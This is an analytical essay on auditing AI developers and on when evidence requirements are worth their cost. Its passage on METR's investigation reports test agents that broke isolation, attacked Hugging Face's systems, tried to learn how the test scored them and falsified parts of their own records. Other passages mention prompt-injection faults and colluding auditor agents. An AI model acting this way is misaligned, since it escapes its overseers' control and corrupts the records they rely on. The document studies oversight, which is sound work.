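AI developers still mostly choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Letting a company choose and pay its own evaluator is the kind of arrangement that failed in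 Gujarat, and here the two firms also have a larger commercial relationship. This conflict of interest doesn't show that Accenture will go easy on Anthropic.

### Independence of the auditor's software

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to check other AI agents, and an agent can share the blind spots of the system it checks even when different people own the two. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore give each audit three scores from 0 to 3:

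- **Principal (P)** measures who controls the auditor. A system that reviews itself scores 0, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3.
- **Substrate (S)** measures how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system. The same model, tools and safeguards score 0. Having no trained component in common scores 3.
- **Evidence (E)** measures who could have altered the records unnoticed. The agent's own account scores 0. Records from protected hardware that can prove which software produced them score 3.

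The overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(P, S, E), because one weak point is enough for someone to get a clean report they don't deserve. A regulator's auditor would get a 0 if they ran the audited company's model on the agent's own account of events.

In the paper's example, an agent compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags any that don't match. The table gives the chance, in the paper's mathematical model, that an audit catches and reports a fault the agent missed.

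| Set-up | Scores (P, S, E) | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Duplicate invoice with a new payee | Operator rewrites the log | Auditing agent colludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team runs a second agent from the same model family on the provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed matching program and protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

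The 5.9% comes from two assumptions. The first is that 90% of the faults the agent misses are ones that any agent of its family would also miss. The second agent can therefore catch only the remaining 10%, and it catches nearly all of those, or 9.9% of the total. The second assumption is that an internal team passes on only 60% of what it finds, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs and observed no audits. Other plausible inputs give figures from 2.0% to 15.7%, and a more cautious assumption about the outside firm's software cuts the firm's worst result from 77.3% to 45.8%. The second set-up's zeros depend less on the chosen inputs, since nobody can spot a rewritten log if the rewriting leaves no trace.

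In the model, an internal audit team could catch more faults than an external firm, contrary to the usual advice to hire an outsider. For three of the four kinds of fault, an external firm that used the same AI model family as the agent caught only 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different software and protected records caught at least 51.6% of every kind. This ranking also depends on the inputs, but it suggests that a company buying an outside audit should ask what software the auditor will use. New York City's Local Law 144 defines an independent auditor without mentioning software.

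Adding AI auditors may not help much either. If *n* auditors' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to auditing.

The overall grade loses information. The internal team with different software gets a 1 because of its weak principal score, yet its worst result in the model is better than that of an audit that scores 2 on all three. Anyone relying on such an audit should read all three scores. The evidence score covers only tampering, so the auditor has to state separately how much of the relevant activity the records capture.

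### Competence

More access doesn't guarantee a better audit. In Yoo (2026), *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, an AI auditor wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. It received only notes about the passage for some reports, and data from inside a second AI model that had processed the passage for others. Human reviewers rated both sets about equally correct, at 4.68 and 4.60 out of 5. But the reports with internal data scored much lower on how well their claims were tied to the text, at 3.25 compared with 4.52 for the reports based only on notes.

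Yoo then gave the auditor, a small model running on local hardware, internal data from the wrong case. The auditor cited this irrelevant material almost as often as it had cited the right material. Of the 60 reports, 39 were mostly correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only the conclusions would have missed this misuse. A stronger model or a human expert might do better, but the result is a reason to read the records an audit report cites rather than just count them.

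The more basic problem for human evaluators is that their methods are immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said that test results are hard to apply outside the settings where researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing gets less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

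Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Accreditation, like the register of auditors in California's AB 1405, could help a company avoid an incompetent auditor, but it wouldn't give auditors a reliable test where none exists.

### Internal audit and compliance reviews

An internal audit team works inside a company but reports to its board rather than to the managers it examines. Listed companies and banks usually have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI developers should use theirs to examine three layers. The team would check whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour at the model layer, whether access controls, logs and monitoring work at the system layer,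 and whether the people who are supposed to approve a release actually do at the governance layer.

Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about models cost the most and go out of date fastest, while findings about governance cost the least and last longest. They cite one major release about every 110 days, or a little over three a year. A yearly audit of the newest model would therefore miss two or three releases, but auditing the release procedure once a year could cover them all.

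A third-party compliance review is narrower, because it checks only whether a company follows its safety framework. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews by May 2025, but most of the twelve companies with frameworks had not. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that outside checks went beyond the abilities of particular models to cover compliance with frameworks.

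Internal auditors can see more than outside reviewers and can watch a process for years. But their employer can dismiss them or cut their budget, and the public rarely sees their findings. Outside reviewers have more credibility and may be able to publish, but they usually see only part of the evidence, for a limited time.

Internal and outside auditors work best together. Internal auditors could record, for each release, whether the required approval came before customers gained access. An outside reviewer could recheck a sample and ask for every case in which managers overruled the internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues favour a similar mixture, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. The White House Accord doesn't require its outside auditors to check the internal auditors in this way.

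### Auditing a vague duty under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Some of the audited duties are easy to check, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements. Others are vague, so checking them requires judgement. For example, a platform must assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections, and adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

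The Act doesn't define how much a measure must reduce a risk to count as effective. Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must reach an independent judgement with reasonable assurance, but has few other benchmarks. If the auditor adopts the platform's, the audit may establish only that the platform did what it had planned. The White House Accord's phrase "operating as intended" has the same weakness.

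Auditors can give a positive opinion, a negative one, or one that is "positive with comments". A "positive with comments" opinion lets an auditor approve a risk assessment while recommending a better method, so two platforms with this opinion may have very different comments. Auditors must also explain which parts they couldn't audit and why.

Critics argue that the first reports were weak for these reasons. Yoo cites Holznagel (2025) and Solarova and colleagues (2026), and summarises their complaint as underspecified criteria, evidence and tests of systemic risk. The case for the audits is that the Act obliges platforms to give auditors access to data and premises and to publish the reports, with some redactions. Regulators and researchers can then dispute an auditor's choice of criteria in public, which they can't do with a confidential review. This is a good defence of the first few rounds,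 but it will become less convincing if the Commission doesn't use the disputes to write clearer criteria, because auditors will keep giving opinions on an unsettled standard.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

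The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning. This material let them conclude that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They could also assess motives. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

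More time and more records changed what the team found. OpenAI initially invited the researchers for two days. After they pointed out gaps in their data, it gave them a broader set of transcripts for the third visit. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, said they discovered how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

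#### What METR could not conclude

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. According to the Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, said the infrastructure compromise was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. METR also couldn't confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report, which it didn't see before publication.

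The records also lacked a small share of the agents' communications and activity. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, using models similar to the ones under investigation. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Ghanem and Al-Bander's substrate score is meant to expose this kind of problem. On their scale, the investigation would probably score 2 for control of the auditor, since METR was a separate organisation with no enforceable right to enter. It would score no more than 1 for software and for evidence, since OpenAI held the transcripts. A low score doesn't make the findings wrong, and OpenAI had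 little reason to invent records this embarrassing.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, though METR's private report had contained over 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That statement is useful because readers can't see the redacted material to judge its importance themselves.

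METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the experience to improve its support for future investigations.

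According to The Decoder, METR later said that investigators conducting a full investigation should also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and determine whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months. The much narrower August investigation established a good deal about what the agents did, but it didn't audit whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments.

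### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. By late November, Anthropic had come closer to keeping its pledge.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted.

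Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers therefore learn little from seeing an evaluator's name on a project unless they also know its tier.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

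| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
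| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal computations during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Some of these terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. But Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised, because they are brief pilots that restrict whom evaluators may talk to and exclude the company's internal chat. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for less than Altman promised.

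Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI is, its remaining staff may now be more cautious about answering evaluators' questions, and a right to see documents would not make up for that.

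Mowshowitz also points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic does allow METR to publish findings about Anthropic's practices. But to judge compliance from those findings, METR would still need a commitment precise enough to make clear what would violate it.

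## When an evidence requirement is worth its cost

An evidence requirement takes staff time even if the party never breaks its promise, because staff have to write, store and check the records. They may also start working to produce good records instead of serving the purpose behind them. Only some promises matter enough to justify these burdens.

### A test for requiring evidence

Before adding an evidence hook to an obligation, whoever writes it can ask five questions:

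- How severe would the harm from a breach be, and could anyone undo it?
- How much could the party gain from a breach that nobody noticed?
- Would a breach come to light anyway?
- Do other people rely on the promise, for instance by dropping precautions of their own?
- What would the evidence cost?

The answers fit into an ordinary cost-benefit formula:

net value = (p₀ − p₁) × H − (R + C + D)

Here p₀ is the chance of a breach without the hook, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the expected harm from a breach. R is the cost of recording and C is the cost of checking. D is distortion, the harm that results when people change their behaviour to suit the check.

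H is larger when the harm is severe or permanent, and when other people rely on the promise. p₀ is larger when the party could gain a lot from an unnoticed breach. If customers would notice a breach within days, the party already has a reason to keep the promise, so a hook can't reduce the chance of a breach by much.

The table applies the formula to two duties over one year. All the numbers are invented.

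| | "We will test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release" | "Our customer-service chatbot will tell every user that it is an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breach without a hook (p₀) | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of breach with a hook (p₁) | 2% | 2% |
| Expected harm from a breach (H) | $50 million | $1 million |
| Benefit, (p₀ − p₁) × H | $4 million | $10,000 |
| Recording (R) | $200,000 | $60,000 |
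| Checking (C) | $500,000 | $30,000 |
| Distortion (D) | $800,000 | $10,000 |
| Net value | +$2.5 million | −$90,000 |

The $50 million could be the expected loss from a 1 in 200 chance that an untested model contributes to a $10 billion disaster. Requiring a log of every chatbot notice fails the test mainly because any user can see whether the notice is missing, so the log adds little.

The result for the testing duty is sensitive to the guesses. If the hook reduced the chance of a breach only from 10% to 8%, the benefit would be $1 million, less than the costs. With the original probabilities, the benefit exceeds the costs if H is above $18.75 million. People who disagree about a hook can at least use the formula to find which number they disagree about.

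The formula probably understates the benefit of a hook, because a record can also reveal a breach early enough to limit the damage. H includes harm to everyone, so a developer that counted only its own losses would use a much smaller value and might reject a hook that was worth having.

### Effort moves to what is measured

Distortion is the hardest drawback to estimate. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain one source with a model of a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a statewide test.

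Suppose a safety team is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage. It divides its time between running a list of standard tests and searching for dangers that aren't on the list. Managers can count only the tests. Each activity is useless without the other, so let the value of a week's work be √(hours of testing × hours of searching). With 20 hours of each, the value is √(20 × 20) = 20.

Now the company pays a bonus for each listed test. An hour of searching is as tiring as an hour of testing but earns nothing extra, so the team stops searching. Even if the bonus persuades the team to work 50 hours, the value is √(50 × 0) = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this, where the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

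The result is less extreme if the tasks compete only partly. If the company can measure testing perfectly, the best bonus in their model is

value of an hour of testing − (value of an hour of searching × hours of searching displaced).

Suppose an extra hour of testing or searching is worth $100. If testing displaces no searching, the best bonus for an hour of testing is the full $100. If each hour of testing displaces half an hour of searching, the best bonus is $50, and if it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. But testing might also give the team ideas about where to search, and if each hour of testing led to an extra half hour of searching, the best bonus would be $150. Rewarding the measurable task can therefore help the unmeasured one, depending on how the two interact.

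A penalty for a missing test report, like a bonus, gives staff a reason to favour tests that produce reports. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A developer could have one team run the audited tests and leave another free to search for problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, while contracts for home renovations rarely do. They think this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. Similarly, a deadline for safety tests is less risky if somebody also checks the quality of the tests.

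The evidence cited for the model comes from settings such as sales staff and fast-food franchises. It supports the general idea, but the table's $800,000 figure for distortion is still a guess.

### Audits can become rituals

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case against the spread of auditing, calling audits "rituals of verification". Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the systems an organisation uses to control its work. The organisation then builds systems that are easy to inspect. Such an audit can reassure everyone involved while revealing little about the work.

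Power described two ways an audit can go wrong. An organisation may keep the audit apart from its real business, with a compliance office producing documents that nobody else reads. Or the audit may come to dominate that business, so that staff value whatever the auditors can check. Verma and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which he described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". They see this process as partly constructive, because auditors and organisations have to work out together what counts as acceptable evidence.

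A ritual audit leaves p₁ close to p₀, as Gujarat's old pollution audits probably did, so it has costs and almost no benefit. The criticism applies best to records of procedures, such as a board-approved policy, and less to a gateway log that can show that an agent sent a particular email without permission. A regulator can look for signs of ritual by checking how often audits find a breach and whether independent checks of the same facts give the same results. The independent checks are more informative, because a long run of clean audits might mean that companies are behaving well.

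### Companies may promise less

A company that expects an audit may withdraw a promise or make it vaguer. This could cancel the benefit of the hook. Suppose the developer in the table would fail to test some model with a probability of 30% if it had made no promise at all. Let *w* be the chance that the demand for evidence leads it to drop the promise. If it does, nobody pays for the hook, but the chance of an untested release rises from 10% to 30%. The net value of the hook, in millions of dollars, becomes

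(1 − w) × 2.5 − w × (0.30 − 0.10) × 50 = 2.5 − 12.5w.

This reaches zero at *w* = 0.2, so if the developer were more than 20% likely to drop its promise, it would be better not to ask for the evidence.

There is little direct evidence on how often companies retreat from commitments because they fear auditors. Anthropic removed its strong commitment to pause, but nobody was auditing that commitment, so fear of auditors is a poor explanation. The New York employers who may have completed bias audits and kept them private are a closer parallel, because publishing the audits could have exposed them to lawsuits.

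A legislature can avoid most of this problem because a company can't withdraw from a statutory duty. If the promise is voluntary, a customer or regulator could start by asking for records the company already keeps. The company could also keep its broad promise as a stated goal and apply the evidence requirement to a narrower minimum.

### Records create new risks

A complete log of an AI agent's emails contains whatever its clients put in their documents. Khan and K S found apparent passwords and other credentials in raw records from coding agents. A leaked log can therefore harm clients, even though keeping it protects them from a careless agent.

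Giving auditors access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator's copy of a model's weights is a second copy that could be stolen. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. They add that hardware for monitoring advanced chips could help governments oversee secretive AI development, but could also allow unreasonable surveillance of legitimate users.

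Companies also have trade secrets to protect, but Verma and colleagues note that companies may invoke them to keep outside auditors away from their models and data, and may deliberately obscure who is responsible for what. The researchers also find that auditors lack adequate legal protection if a company sues them over access to information.

Litigation may affect the quality of records most directly. If an engineer writes that a model "failed badly" on a safety test, a claimant's lawyer may later read that sentence to a jury. The engineer's manager might then ask staff to discuss failures by phone. The company would still have a record, but staff would be less candid in it.

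A carefully written evidence requirement can reduce these risks by limiting who sees a record, which fields they see and how long the company keeps it. The risk of litigation is harder to reduce. A legislature could stop claimants from using a company's candid self-assessments as evidence, while still letting them obtain the underlying test results. This would encourage candour but make it harder for some injured people to prove their case. A company that tested carefully may also want its records in court, because they could be its best defence.

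### Small developers bear more of the cost

Much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on the size of the company. Recording and checking for the testing duty in the table cost $700,000 a year, which would be 0.007% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion but 7% for one with sales of $10 million. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming because they move quickly between projects. At a small company, writing the records may also take time from the person who fixes the model.

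SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit compliance costs for small companies by placing their main duties on large developers. But size is only a rough guide to danger. A ten-person company that adapts a model to design viruses could do more harm than a large company that sells a writing assistant. An exemption based on possible harm would be better targeted, and a regulator could provide free logging software to small companies that don't qualify for the exemption.

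### A passed audit can reassure too much

People's reliance on a promise is a reason to audit it, but the audit can also increase that reliance. Suppose a bank tests every model before using it, then stops testing when it reads that a developer has passed an independent audit. If the auditor only confirmed that a test report existed on the release date, the bank has replaced its own testing with a much weaker safeguard.

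Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, warns about a similar mistake. Reilly proposes a register of AI systems that would include each company's own classification of its system's risk. A reader who treats that classification as a fact about the system will be misled. Auditors can reduce this problem by stating the limits of their work in the headline finding. "The developer filed a test report before each release; we did not assess the tests" is less impressive than "passed", but the bank would know to keep testing.

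### What happens on the days when nobody checks

One way to save money is to check less often. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied the effects of monitoring air pollution less often in the United States. Counties must keep fine-particle levels below national limits. Because monitoring is expensive, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure the air only once every six days, on a schedule it publishes before the year begins.

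Zou used satellite readings to estimate daily pollution around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. On average, the air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% when the county's average for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when recent pollution was far below the limit.

Several comparisons suggest that the schedule caused the gap. There was no gap at sites that measured the air every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants without a legal limit. After 490 of the sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. Local governments seem to have played a part, as they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings urging people to drive less and save energy.

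Sites that measured the air every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which could easily have been chance. Zou therefore suggests that doubling the frequency might remove much of the problem, but he found signs that even this schedule could be gamed at sites far from any daily monitor.

A developer that knows its evaluator comes every January can put its records in order in December. In Zou's study, the effect of predictable monitoring was small on average but largest when a county was most at risk of breaking the rules, which is when accurate measurement matters most. The effect could be greater at an AI company, because one management team controls the company's systems, while a county has to influence many separate polluters.

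Checks can also fail if the party being checked controls when the instruments run. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors and found, in 14 metropolitan areas, clusters of monitors that tended to shut down when local governments had forecast bad air. An auditor should therefore look at when the gaps in a company's log occurred as well as how long they lasted.

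### Cheaper ways to check

#### Risk tiers and random sampling

A regulator can save the most expensive checks for the duties where a breach would do the most harm. For a minor duty, the company might keep a record and produce it only on request. For a more serious one, an auditor could check a random sample, and software could check each of the most dangerous actions before it goes ahead. The EU AI Act has tiers of this kind, and Verma and colleagues point out that it requires outside audits only for certain high-risk systems. But tiers give companies a reason to describe their systems in ways that put them in a lower one.

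Random sampling also avoids the problem of the published calendar, because nobody knows in advance which cases the auditor will choose. If a fraction *f* of cases break the rule and the auditor checks *n* cases at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails and 1% of them lack the required approval. A sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of these. If only one email lacks approval, the chance falls to 2%. Sampling is therefore good at catching repeated breaches, but isn't suitable if a single breach could be catastrophic.

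*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this idea to companies that pay a cloud provider to customise a model. The provider saves fingerprints of each block of the computation as it runs. The customer then verifies a random selection of blocks, and the provider doesn't learn which ones until the audit. The chance of catching a dishonest provider grows with each audit.

Reducing checks may save less money than one would expect. According to EPA estimates that Zou cites, an air monitoring site cost about $21,000 a year if it took measurements every sixth day and $41,000 if it took them daily, so six times as many measurements cost only about twice as much. Similarly, once a company has built a reliable log, checking more of it may be fairly cheap.

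#### Proof drills

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes a small test of whether a company's records are usable. A reviewer picks one recent case in which AI influenced the outcome, and the company must reconstruct that case from its records within a fixed time. The essay suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

Suppose a company uses AI to sort customer complaints and gave a low priority to one about safety. The file would contain:

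- a time-stamped trail of the complaint, the system's output, any human edits and the action taken
- the version of the model, its instructions and its settings on that day
- the sources of the information that shaped the decision
- the person responsible, the checks they made, and any changes to the system afterwards

If the company can't produce the file, that doesn't prove wrongdoing. The reviewer records a weakness, someone fixes it, and the company tries again.

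A drill should be cheap and is hard to pass with policy documents alone, but it covers only one case. It can't show that the company handled other complaints properly or that its list of complaints is complete. The reviewer should pick the case, since a company could prepare one good file. The proposal comes from an opinion piece and has not been tested in a trial, so its cost and failure rate are unknown.

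#### Selective disclosure

An auditor who needs one fact from a record shouldn't have to see all of it. Reilly describes a way to do this in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. For each field in a record, such as the types of data a system uses, software generates a long random number called a salt, computes a hash of the field's name, the salt and the value, and publishes only the hash. To reveal a field, the company gives the auditor its value and salt. The auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one, while the other fields stay hidden.

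The method also helps companies comply with privacy law. If a company has to erase someone's data, it destroys the value and the salt. Nobody can then recover the data from the hash, but the hash stays in the log, so the rest of the log still passes its integrity checks.

Selective disclosure protects secrets but does not ensure that the records are true. Reilly concedes that registers "cannot detect a determined liar" and can only show when the lie was told and who told it. Whoever chooses which fields to reveal could also leave out the embarrassing ones, so the obligation should name the fields that an auditor may open.

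### Audits in secure hardware

A developer may not want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor may not want to give the developer its test questions, in case the developer trains the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, get around this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. An audit has four steps:

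1. The enclave starts up, and the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it has loaded.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests.
3. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the overall result, along with a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model and the tests.
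4. The statement goes into a public log. When customers later use the model in an enclave, they can verify that it is the one the auditor tested.

The last step would deal with a common weakness of audits: a company can test one version of a model and sell another.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They had to run it on ordinary processors because the enclaves they used didn't support the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

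| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same kind of processor without one and, by the paper's prices, about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times compared with the GPU, but that figure is for a processor without an enclave.

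For a modest audit, time would be a bigger obstacle than money. A test using 10 million tokens would cost about $580 in the enclave, which is trivial for a developer, but it would take one machine about 63 days, compared with 14 hours on the GPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that running the enclave on a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times, though they haven't built one.

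Companies already run models in secure hardware for other purposes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that does this and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved.

Accuracy was lower in the enclave partly because the model had to be compressed to fit in memory. An auditor would therefore test a slightly different model unless customers received the compressed version too. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model.

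### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing the weights. It relies on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from changing them later. It then runs the model and generates a proof that the output came from those weights.

Anyone can check such a proof quickly, but generating it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that a proof for a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. One company claims to have proved a 31-billion-parameter model's output at 53 tokens per second, which would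 be much faster, but the claim comes from its own blog and hasn't been peer reviewed. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the technology as needing more research and finds that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered it.

Auditors can make an evidence requirement less burdensome by asking for less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires the developer to prove only how the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores will pass. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, generating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. The researchers measured the model's main operations separately, so these times don't cover a complete audit.

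Proofs are already practical for much simpler models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for models that work on tables of data, such as those a lender might use to score applicants. *NanoZK* (2026) is aimed at language models in settings where people can wait minutes for a proof, such as medical or legal decisions, and excludes live conversation. It also lets an auditor with a limited budget focus on the parts of a model where a change would affect the output most.

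Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when both sides accept the test but neither trusts the other with its secrets. They cannot show that a test was good, or reveal a model that the developer never submitted.

### Three regimes

Whoever writes a set of obligations also has to decide which ones need an evidence requirement by default, when nobody has considered whether they should have one. There are three main options.

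| Regime | How it works | Likely mistake | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditable by default, with stated exemptions | Every obligation needs a hook unless the writer gives a reason for leaving it out | Paying for evidence that nobody needs | Legal duties where a breach could do severe or permanent harm |
| Auditable only where required | An obligation has no hook unless a rule calls for one | Missing a duty that needed evidence | Minor duties, or breaches that would show anyway |
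| Labelled mixture | Each obligation carries a label such as "auditable", "internal" or "aspirational" | Using a weak label to avoid scrutiny | Voluntary commitments |

(Making obligations auditable by default is compatible with treating them as non-auditable until someone names the evidence. The former tells writers what to include, and the latter tells readers what to assume if the writers didn't include it.)

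In the invented figures for the two duties, leaving out the hook for the testing duty loses $2.5 million a year, while wrongly requiring one for the chatbot duty wastes $90,000. If other duties resemble these two, making obligations auditable by default is better unless it adds about 28 or more unnecessary hooks for every necessary one it saves. With a long list of minor duties, the default could easily reach that ratio.

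The exemptions should be public and specific. Readers can dispute a reason such as "any user can see whether the notice is missing", whereas "proportionality" could justify almost any exemption. A company that wants an exemption because of trade secrets should first have to explain why selective disclosure or an enclave wouldn't protect them.

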